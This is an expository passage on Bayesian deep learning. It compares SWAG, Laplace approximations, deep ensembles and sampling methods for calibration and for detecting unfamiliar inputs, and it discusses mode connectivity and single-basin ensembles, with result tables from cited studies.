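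### Gaussians over low-rank adapters

Large language models are often fine-tuned on small datasets, and fine-tuning tends to make them overconfident. To save memory, researchers usually fit the Gaussian only to the extra weights that LoRA adds, known as low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a trained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

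where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Fine-tuning changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $r = 8$, they have 65,536 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Even SWAG's 22 stored vectors then take less than a tenth of the memory of $W_0$.

The drawback of this saving is that the Gaussian leaves out any uncertainty about the frozen weights. Like the Laplace Gaussians discussed earlier, it also depends on how the weights are scaled, so doubling $B$ and halving $A$ can change the Gaussian even though the model stays the same.

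*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) tested SWAG on LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned separately on four sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science questions. SWAG used a constant learning rate and 15 samples per prediction. Each cell below gives accuracy, then NLL.

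| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9%, 0.68 | 76.2%, 0.69 | 78.3%, 0.68 | 57.8%, 1.14 |
| Ensemble of five | 78.0%, 0.68 | 76.8%, 0.65 | 77.5%, 0.67 | 57.6%, 1.08 |
| SWA | 81.2%, 1.00 | 77.0%, 0.89 | 82.7%, 1.06 | 63.5%, 1.87 |
| SWAG | 81.9%, 0.60 | 77.0%, 0.79 | 80.9%, 0.62 | 62.3%, 1.12 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 78.9%, 0.65 | not tested | 85.1%, 0.49 | 65.3%, 0.88 |

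Unlike in image classifiers, averaging the weights made NLL much worse on all four datasets, although it again raised accuracy. This means the model's confidence rose more than its extra correct answers justified. Sampling from the Gaussian reversed half of the increase in NLL on CommonsenseQA and all of it on the other three datasets, with little loss of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, ECE was 9.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.9% with SWA and 4.8% with SWAG.

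One SWAG Gaussian had a clearly better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the four datasets. On the hard ARC questions the difference was within the variation between runs, and on CommonsenseQA SWAG was worse, with an ECE of 11.0% compared with 6.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. An ensemble of five separately fine-tuned models did little better than a single model, so it is less impressive that SWAG matched ensembles on some of these datasets than that it did so on CIFAR-100.

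The Laplace version fits its Gaussian to the adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. On the ARC questions, its results look stronger than those of a single SWAG Gaussian. But Onal and colleagues copied the Laplace results from the paper that introduced the method, so differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the gap. Restricting the Laplace Gaussian to adapters in the last layer gave a worse NLL, between 0.87 and 1.21, on all three datasets tested. Daxberger and colleagues usually found the opposite for image classifiers, where the last layer alone was the better choice.

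More recent evidence from other large models is less favourable to SWAG. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, fitted SWAG to the adapters of ClimaX, a weather model with 108 million weights. They drew 19 forecasts for three days ahead and counted how many fell below the actual outcome at each place. If a method is calibrated, every count from 0 to 19 is equally common. They measured how far the counts were from this ideal by the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the observed and ideal cumulative distributions.

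SWAG's distance was 0.225. A method would have the same distance if all 19 of its forecasts were too high half the time and all 19 were too low the other half. SWAG's forecasts were accurate on average, but they varied so little that they gave almost no indication of the likely error. The variational method IVON did no better, with a distance of 0.238. Combining SWAG Gaussians from ten training runs gave 0.224, so having too few modes was not the main problem, at least among solutions that share the same frozen weights.

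The main fault was the overall width of SWAG's spread of forecasts. When Yadav and colleagues multiplied each forecast's deviation from the average forecast by a single factor, chosen on a held-out year of weather, SWAG's distance fell to 0.068. Their own method, which randomises the model's internal attention weights, reached 0.047 without this correction, though it also needs held-out data to set its level of randomness. Rescaling had a similar effect in a time-series forecasting model. On one dataset of electricity transformer measurements, the 95% intervals of SWAG and the other competing methods contained between 4% and 34% of outcomes before rescaling and between 93% and 96% afterwards. On these models, SWAG needed the kind of held-out correction that Maddox and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

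## How much variety of prediction one mode contains

Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled around one solution disagree little in their predictions. This may be because one mode contains few functions that fit the data but differ on other inputs, or because it contains many that Gaussians and similar methods miss. Later experiments show that a mode contains more variety than the usual methods find, but the search that found the most variety used separately trained networks as guides.

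### Different modes with identical predictions

The number of modes says little about the number of different functions. Take a network with one input and two hidden units, the first with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, the second with −1 and 3. Its output is

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Swapping the two units gives a different point in weight space but the same function, so the posterior has two peaks of equal height. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input.

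Because of this, an approximation with a single peak may settle between equivalent modes, which harms its predictions, as *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows. The paper proposes averaging the approximation over all orderings of the units. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) instead fixes selected weights as constants so that only one of the equivalent modes remains. SWAG and the Laplace approximation mostly avoid the problem because they build their Gaussians around a solution that training has found.

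Symmetry might also explain why separately trained networks seem to lie in different modes. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) summarises a 2022 conjecture that suitably reordering the networks' hidden units would place them all in one roughly convex basin. Reordering doesn't change any network's predictions, so that basin would contain all the variety of a deep ensemble.

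Researchers test the conjecture by matching similar units in two networks and measuring the loss along the straight line between the aligned weights. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) cites near-zero loss barriers between aligned residual networks on CIFAR-10, with lower barriers in wider networks and higher ones in deeper networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues cite a ResNet-20 that needed 32 times the usual width, and find that widening itself makes a straight low-loss path much more likely.

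In their explanation, each layer of the averaged network outputs approximately a weighted sum of the two original networks' outputs at that layer. Two networks joined by a low-loss line can therefore compute different functions, since a wide network may have room for both computations.

Aligning more than two networks is harder. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, averaged the weights of five separately trained ResNet-20s in random proportions. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network's accuracy was typically 71.7 percentage points below that of its members. Aligning four of the networks with the fifth reduced this gap to 25.8 points, and aligning all five with one another reduced it to 14.6. On CIFAR-100, joint alignment reduced the gap only from 68.2 to 41.0 points. Reordering did not bring a whole ensemble of networks this size into one basin.

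Separate training runs also find different functions, not only reordered copies of the same network. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and measured the mutual information between the predictions of pairs of networks. It varied very little from pair to pair, and they found no sign that any two networks had learned nearly the same function.

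### Curves of low loss

Two solutions with a high barrier on the straight line between them may still belong to one connected region. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) introduced a way to find curved paths between them. One version fixes two trained solutions $w_0$ and $w_1$ and adds a third, adjustable weight vector $\theta$ that bends the path:

$$b(t) = (1-t)^2 w_0 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

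Each training step picks a random $t$, computes the loss of the network with weights $b(t)$, and changes $\theta$ to reduce it. If this succeeds, every network along the curve fits the data well. Not all the early examples joined independent solutions. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that the two ImageNet networks in the 2018 paper started from the same pretrained weights.

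The two-unit network shows how such curves can arise if it has a third hidden unit whose weights are both zero. Multiplying both weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number $s$ multiplies its contribution to the output by $s^2$. One can therefore move the first unit into the empty position by scaling the original by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ and the new copy by $\sqrt{\rho}$ as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. Their contributions always add up to $(1-\rho) + \rho = 1$ times the original, so the function never changes. The sum of squared weights also stays constant, so the posterior density does too under a Gaussian prior with equal variances. Three such moves swap the original two units.

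*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) studies these surfaces of equal probability, which appear when a network has more units than it needs. The surfaces are curved. Halfway along a straight line between the start and end of one move, both copies have a scale of 0.5 and contribute 0.25 each, so the unit has lost half its output. A Gaussian spreads along straight directions, so one wide enough to reach both ends also includes many networks like the one at the halfway point.

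All networks on this path compute the same function, but predictions change along the curves between separately trained solutions. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019), the predicted labels along such a curve on CIFAR-10 changed steadily over the first half and then stayed constant.

### Sampling along a curve

*Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* uses these curves to make Bayesian averaging easier. It restricts the weights to

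$$w = \hat{w} + Pz$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a good solution, the columns of $P$ are a few chosen directions, and $z$ holds one coordinate for each. The method then samples only $z$, which may have as few as two entries. The directions can be random, follow the main movements of late SGD iterates, or span the plane that contains a low-loss curve between two solutions. The table shows the results for the 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100.

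| Directions | Dimensions | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.686 | 80.2% |
| Main movements of SGD | 10 | 0.665 | 80.5% |
| Plane of a low-loss curve | 2 | 0.649 | 81.6% |

The curve's NLL nearly matches that of Maddox and colleagues' ensemble of five ordinary networks. However, it is only about 0.01 better than the NLL of SWAG from a single run, and it varied by about that much between runs. Building the curve takes about as much computation as training three networks.

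A regression problem with one input variable showed more clearly which directions give varied predictions. Along random directions, uncertainty hardly grew with distance from the data. It did grow along the main directions of SGD's movement, although *Bayesian Semi-structured Subspace Inference* (2024) notes that these typically cover one mode. The curve gave the greatest variety of functions. Neither a Gaussian nor a much more flexible variational distribution could fit the bent region around the curve, but elliptical slice sampling, a Markov chain method, could follow it.

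These samples come from a modified posterior over the curve's plane, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/10,000 so that the 50,000 training images have the weight of five. Without this change, the posterior would shrink almost to a point, because the plane has only two coordinates. The results therefore show that varied, accurate networks exist along the curve, but not that the true posterior gives them much probability.

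The curve also requires a second trained solution, so it does not show what one could find from a single start. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) jointly train all the points that define the curve, starting from random values, so they need no fixed endpoints. They then sample from a tunnel around the curve. On each of five regression datasets, a tunnel in a 20-dimensional subspace had lower prediction error than a deep ensemble. On measurements of aerofoil noise, the error was 0.18 for the tunnel and 0.30 for the ensemble, while long Markov chains reached 0.15.

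The tunnel's advantage in likelihood was much larger, but that comparison is doubtful. On two datasets where its errors were small, the ensemble scored about −0.91, almost exactly the score of a perfect prediction with a stated standard deviation of 1. This suggests that the ensemble's noise level was not fitted to the data. The networks also had only three hidden layers of 16 units.

### Ensembles confined to one basin

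Lion and colleagues directly tested how good an ensemble can be if all its members must lie in one basin. They required that averaging the members' weights, in any proportions, reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. This is stricter than requiring a curved path between members, because every straight line between them must also stay in the basin.

Two methods kept the ensemble members in one basin. The first trained one network, then continued at a constant learning rate and saved a copy after each additional period as long as a full training run. The second relied on an earlier finding that SGD soon settles into one basin. After a shared start of 10 to 40 epochs, training split into five runs with different batch orders, and all five ended in the same basin. Both ensembles had a training budget set to match that of five separate runs, and each member received at least as much training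 as the shared start allowed.

They then asked whether one basin also contains the functions of a deep ensemble. Starting again from the shared early weights, they trained each new network to imitate a different member of a separately trained ensemble. This technique, distillation, rewards the new network for matching the ensemble member's full set of probabilities as well as for giving the correct label. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-20.

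| Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, on average | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
| Five copies from one long run | 94.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Five runs from a shared early start | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Five runs from a shared early start, distilled | 94.5% | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Five runs from separate starts | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

When confined to one basin, the better of the two undistilled ensembles lost 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Distillation recovered about three quarters of the loss on CIFAR-100 and nine tenths on Tiny ImageNet, while keeping the members in one basin. For vision transformers trained from scratch, it recovered only between a third and three fifths of the loss.

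These figures overstate how much variety distillation recovered, because distillation also made each network more accurate on its own. On CIFAR-100, average member accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.3%. Averaging the five networks' predictions then added 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 without distillation and 4.7 for separately started networks.

Lion and colleagues also applied distillation to separately started networks, which makes the comparison fairer because the members are then of nearly equal quality. These networks had an individual accuracy of 75.2%, and averaging them added 3.2 points. Averaging within one basin therefore gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging across several on CIFAR-100, and about 85% on Tiny ImageNet.

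The basin therefore contains much of the useful variety, and ordinary methods miss part of it. SWAG is especially disadvantaged because it starts exploring when training is nearly finished, whereas the five runs from a shared start separated early. But distillation is not a practical replacement for an ensemble, because it requires the ensemble first. Finding five good networks in a basin also doesn't show how much posterior probability lies near them, so a perfect sampler confined to that basin might rarely visit networks like them.

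The distilled ensembles were about as robust as deep ensembles to corrupted images, but Lion and colleagues did not test the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy is an incomplete measure of variety for that task. Laurent and colleagues measured mutual information directly in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs.

| Samples | Accuracy | Mutual information, familiar images | Mutual information, house numbers |
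|---|---|---|---|
| One SWAG Gaussian | 66.7% | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| One Laplace Gaussian | 70.7% | 0.313 | 0.706 |
| Ten separately trained networks | 75.9% | 0.265 | 0.901 |

On house numbers, the Laplace samples disagreed almost five times as much as SWAG's, so covering one mode does not always produce disagreement as low as SWAG's. The Laplace samples disagreed even more on Tiny ImageNet, but many of them were probably damaged networks, because their averaged predictions were right only 29.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the ensemble.

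### Evidence from long sampling chains

Markov chains can also explore the part of a posterior reachable from one solution, without assuming that the posterior has any particular shape. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, yet their chain produced diverse predictions from one starting point. They infer that the posterior has connected regions that contain many different functions.

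*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the same chains and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. The differences clearly exceeded the variation within a chain, which suggests that each chain explored a different set of functions. One connected region can therefore provide a lot of variety without containing all the functions found in other regions.

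Whether modes are separate in practice also depends on the sampler. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Connecting the Dots* that two modes are effectively disconnected if a sampler cannot cross the region between them, even if the probability there is not zero. For example, *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) ran four chains from different solutions of the same network. With two samplers, the chains converged to the same results from every start. With a third, the Boomerang sampler, each chain moved in small orbits around its starting solution. A Gaussian around one of those solutions would also stay close to it.

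Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains on small networks. In the smallest, chains stayed in distinct modes, but in larger ones the distributions of individual weights merged into smooth shapes and a sampler recovered more varied functions. The smooth shapes are weak evidence that the posterior is connected, because pooling chains whose hidden units are ordered differently can fill the gaps in a plot of one or two weights.

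In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, the likelihood of test data stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, for both a fully connected network and a convolutional one. There therefore seem to be far fewer different functions that matter for prediction than there are modes, but one chain was not enough to cover them. Sommer and colleagues recommend starting the chains from the members of a deep ensemble.

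### Networks with the same pretrained start

Many networks now start from pretrained weights instead of random ones, which weakens the contrast between one mode and several. Pretraining acts like a much longer version of the shared early start in Lion and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning then changes the weights relatively little, so runs that differ in batch order, or in the random values of a new output layer, usually end in the same basin. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) notes that companies seldom release several pretrained copies of a large model because each is expensive to train. An ensemble of fine-tuned models may therefore cover only one mode.

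*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an ensemble loses when its networks stay in one basin, using ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. It compared ensembles of five networks that shared one pretrained start with ensembles in which each network had its own. Accuracy did not drop significantly along straight lines between networks with a shared start, which confirms that these networks lay in one basin.

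The researchers also developed StarSSE, which searches that basin better. It fine-tunes one network, then trains each additional network starting from that one, raising the learning rate and then lowering it again.

| Task | Shared start | StarSSE | Separate pretrained starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| SUN-397 (photographs of scenes) | 62.2% | 64.2% | 64.7% |

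On the two harder tasks, StarSSE closed more than half of the gap without any information from other basins. With self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabeled images, it closed a little under half. When the researchers raised the learning rate or lengthened the cycles enough to leave the basin, individual networks lost the benefit of pretraining and the ensemble got worse.

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) therefore gets variety by using several pretrained networks, choosing the most suitable ones before fine-tuning. When only one pretrained network is available, comparing a Gaussian with an "ensemble" of transformers fine-tuned from it may amount to comparing two ways of exploring the same mode. This may be why five fine-tuned language models did little better than one in Onal and colleagues' tests, and why ten SWAG Gaussians did no better than one on Yadav and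 colleagues' weather model.

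## How much detection of unfamiliar inputs is lost with one Gaussian

A common criticism of SWAG is that it calibrates a network well on familiar data but detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, because it covers only one mode. Gillis and Trappenberg say almost exactly this. Many comparisons of one Gaussian with an ensemble measure how well calibrated the predictions remain when familiar kinds of input change. Ensembles often have a clear advantage in these comparisons, but they don't test detection of unfamiliar inputs. There is less evidence on detection. A 2026 study that ran both methods on the same networks found no loss, and indirect evidence suggests a small loss on standard image datasets.

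### SWAG's test with five classes

Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on images from all ten. For each method they made two histograms of the entropy of its predictions, one for the familiar classes and one for the unfamiliar ones. They measured the difference between the histograms by adding the KL divergences in both directions:

$$D = \sum_b (p_b - q_b)\,\log\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

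where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of familiar and unfamiliar images in bin $b$.

| Method | Difference between histograms |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| SGD | 3.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

Plain SGD scored higher than dropout and only 5% lower than SWAG, although the paper's text names SWAG and dropout as the best methods. Moving the weights from the SGD solution to the SWA mean nearly halved the score, and sampling around that mean brought it back to slightly above SGD's.

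The measure is also a poor substitute for AUROC. It would have the same value if the familiar and unfamiliar images swapped entropy distributions, but a detector that flags high entropy would then flag the wrong images. It is sensitive to rare values too. Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins by $10^{-7}$, so a bin with 1% of the familiar images and none of the unfamiliar ones adds about 0.12 to the score. The test did not include a deep ensemble, so we can't tell from it how much detection is lost by staying in one mode.

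### Calibration on shifted data

Maddox and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, whose photographs show similar classes but come from a different source. The Wide ResNet's ECE was 0.1561 with SGD, 0.1371 with SWA and temperature scaling, and 0.1017 with SWAG. SWAG's ECE was about a third lower than SGD's for all three architectures, but 0.1017 is still more than eleven times SWAG's ECE on CIFAR-10's own test images. The test measured how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy on shifted images, but not whether SWAG's uncertainty could separate STL-10 images from CIFAR-10 images.

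Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation on shifted data to a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which ensembles did best and variational inference worst. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Monte Carlo dropout also generally did worse than ensembles, especially in detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a different residual network and closely reproduced the results on familiar and shifted images. The 2019 comparison did not include SWAG, so its results for other single-mode methods may not apply to SWAG.

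Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) included SWAG in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. They used six datasets from the WILDS collection, in which the shift comes from real applications: photographs from new wildlife cameras, satellite images from different years, microscope images from new laboratory batches, satellite images for estimating wealth, online comments and product reviews. They also used CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions.

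Their main measure of calibration was a signed version of ECE, which drops the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but Seligmann and colleagues found that most models erred almost entirely in one direction. The table gives the signed error for the image classifiers.

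| Test images | Ordinary network | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | −0.140 | −0.117 | −0.015 |
| Satellite images, different years | −0.353 | −0.327 | −0.128 |
| Cells, new laboratory batches | −0.262 | −0.301 | −0.061 |
| CIFAR-10, no corruption | −0.045 | +0.042 | +0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | −0.217 | −0.012 | −0.075 |

On the three WILDS tasks, SWAG was almost as overconfident as an ordinary network or more overconfident, while the ensemble removed most of the overconfidence. Ensembles of other single-mode methods also improved on their members. But SWAG's settings may not have been the best for these tasks. It used the same learning-rate schedule as the other methods, and on the satellite images the rate fell steadily, which would make the Gaussian narrower.

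SWAG did better than the ensemble on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, partly because it was underconfident to begin with and partly because its confidence fell more in response to the corruption. Average confidence fell from 0.879 to 0.708 with SWAG and from 0.941 to 0.808 with the ensemble, while accuracy fell by similar amounts. Although SWAG uses only one Gaussian, its predicted probabilities were also closer to the reference average from Izmailov and colleagues' Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples than those of the ensemble of separately trained networks. The total variation distance was 0.277 for SWAG and 0.310 for the ensemble.

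Ensembles lost their advantage when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. A single model had an accuracy of 42.0% on the group of comments it classified worst, with a calibration error of 0.353. An ensemble had an accuracy of 41.9% and a calibration error of 0.349. SWAG was the least confident method on both text tasks, and Seligmann and colleagues report that it was the best calibrated in this setting.

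Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned language models all ended in the same mode because they started close together. That can't be the whole explanation, because the WILDS image classifiers also shared pretrained starting weights and ensembling them still helped a lot. Those classifiers may have reached different modes, or they may have differed within one mode in ways that SWAG missed. Lion and colleagues' experiments suggest the second is possible.

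### Detection with the same networks

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) directly compare AUROC in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two kinds of network to label each four-second window of a mouse's electrical recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The unfamiliar recordings came from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories and from rats. To detect them, the researchers averaged the entropy of the predictions over each 24-hour recording.

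| Measure | Network | Ordinary | SWAG | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, familiar recordings | U-Sleep | 0.186 | 0.138 | 0.142 |
| | CNN-GRU | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| NLL, unfamiliar recordings | U-Sleep | 0.481 | 0.376 | 0.299 |
| | CNN-GRU | 0.423 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| AUROC | U-Sleep | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | CNN-GRU | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

SWAG detected unfamiliar recordings as well as the ensemble did, although SWAG's predictions on them were worse. The ensemble's uncertainty was more useful for deciding which windows to hand to a human expert. With U-Sleep, the error on the windows that were not handed over, averaged over different shares of windows kept, was 2.7% for the ensemble and 4.1% for SWAG.

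Most of SWAG's gain in detection came from averaging the weights. SWA alone had an AUROC of 0.80 for U-Sleep and 0.84 for CNN-GRU. A stronger ensemble, made of ten SWA networks, reached 0.83 and 0.85. SWAG's single Gaussian scored 0.01 and 0.02 lower than that ensemble, and these differences are within the variation between SWAG runs. The loss is not this small for every Gaussian, since last-layer Laplace had the same AUROC as the ordinary network in both cases.

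This is good evidence that the loss is not large in every application, but it may not apply to single images. A day's recording contains 21,600 windows, and averaging over them could hide differences in how well the methods perform on any one window. The unfamiliar recordings also contained the same three sleep stages as the training data, whereas every label the network can give a picture of an unknown object is wrong.

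Good detection also didn't require good probabilities. Two older sleep-scoring systems had higher AUROCs (0.86 and 0.88) than all the Bayesian methods, but far worse NLLs on unfamiliar recordings (0.863 and 0.676).

### Small training sets

One Gaussian can greatly improve detection of unfamiliar inputs when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained small networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits. They compared the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions with that of predictions averaged over 500 samples from a mean-field Gaussian. The unfamiliar images showed clothing, characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in printed fonts.

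| Training digits | Average AUROC, ordinary network | Average AUROC, mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 |

With 500 digits, the ordinary network did worse than guessing on average. Its AUROC for characters from many alphabets was 0.145, so it was usually more certain about an unfamiliar character than about a digit. The Gaussian's AUROC for the same characters was 0.991.

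The training method may account for part of this difference. With 500 training digits, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of familiar test digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%, so the ordinary network was also worse at classification. With 5,000, the accuracies were close, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but the Gaussian was still much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The gain nearly disappeared when Raina and Schmah fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Gaussian. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the Gaussian's samples, reached only 0.687, so it was a much weaker signal than total entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this weakness to their choice of prior. That is plausible because detection depends on the prior, but they did not test other priors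 on the same task or include an ensemble.

### Measuring distance between features

Some detectors avoid the choice between one mode and several by ignoring uncertainty about the weights. They compare the network's internal features for a new input with its features for the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top S^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

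where $h(x)$ is the feature vector of the input, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, and $S$ the covariance of the features within classes. Suppose the nearest class has its mean at (0, 0), and the two features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance. An input at (2, 0) has a distance of 4/4 = 1, while one at (0, 2) has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16, because the second feature rarely varies that much within a class.

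A detector of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.991 for house numbers in Izmailov and colleagues' tests, far above their near-exact Bayesian average. It doesn't do so well everywhere. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, which show something quite different. For CIFAR-10, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places as far. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) reports these AUROCs for ordinary networks:

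| Training data | Confidence, near | Distance, near | Confidence, far | Distance, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.804 | 0.588 | 0.776 | 0.701 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.902 | 0.749 |

Distance did slightly worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 and much worse on the tasks with more classes. When Raina and Schmah trained an ordinary network on 500 digits, the distance from an input's logits to those of nearby training images gave an average AUROC of 0.860, as good as the Gaussian's entropy. On CIFAR-10, they got 0.818 with the same kind of distance, well below the 0.905 from ordinary entropy.

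A network can also learn features that are better suited to measuring distance. Training can map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, and the distance between their features then can't distinguish them. Spectral normalisation reduces this risk by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, so that inputs far apart tend to stay apart. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) combines spectral normalisation with an estimate of how densely the training data cover each region of feature space. A related method, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

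Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and detection, with about as much computation as one ordinary prediction. They also warn that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training. Seligmann and colleagues' results support this warning, at least for calibration. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, SNGP was more overconfident than an ordinary network, with a signed error of −0.160.

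### The likely loss on near and far images

For images, the loss in detection from using one Gaussian has to be estimated from separate experiments. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) gives OpenOOD results for ordinary deep ensembles. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) tested SWAG with 64 samples, and *VOLTA* (2026) tested it on held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet. The table combines their AUROCs with some of those above.

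| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | One Gaussian | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near, OpenOOD | 0.877 | – | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | Near, CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.834 (mean-field) | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, half the classes | Near, the other half | – | 0.560 (SWAG) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Far, OpenOOD | 0.910 | – | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far, house numbers | 0.864 | 0.879 (SWAG) | – |
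| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | Far, house numbers | 0.908 | 0.911 (mean-field) | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Far, handwritten characters | 0.767 | 0.731 (SWAG) | – |

The ensemble improved on an ordinary network's AUROC by 0.034 for near images and 0.026 for far ones, although the two sets of figures come from different papers and the training may have differed. SWAG gained 0.015 on house numbers here and 0.022 in Shen and colleagues' tests. If these gains are typical, using SWAG instead of an ensemble lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on far images. The loss on near images may be larger, perhaps 0.03, but that estimate is based on the small gain of a mean-field Gaussian, and SWAG could do better. A loss of 0.03 means the detector puts three more pairs of images in every hundred in the wrong order.

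This loss in detection is much smaller than the gap in disagreement suggests. In Laurent and colleagues' experiment, separately trained networks had six times as much mutual information on house numbers as SWAG's samples. But these AUROCs mostly come from entropy or confidence, and a single network is already less certain about many unfamiliar images. The missing variance between modes matters more to a detector that uses only mutual information.

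It is also unclear how much of an ensemble's gain comes from disagreement on unfamiliar images. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that an ensemble was about as confident as a single network on near images, but detected them better because it was more confident on familiar images. Averaging alone can't produce this higher confidence, because the highest averaged probability is never larger than the average of the networks' highest probabilities. The ensemble's members must have been more confident than the single network it was compared with, so some of the gain probably came from differences in training.

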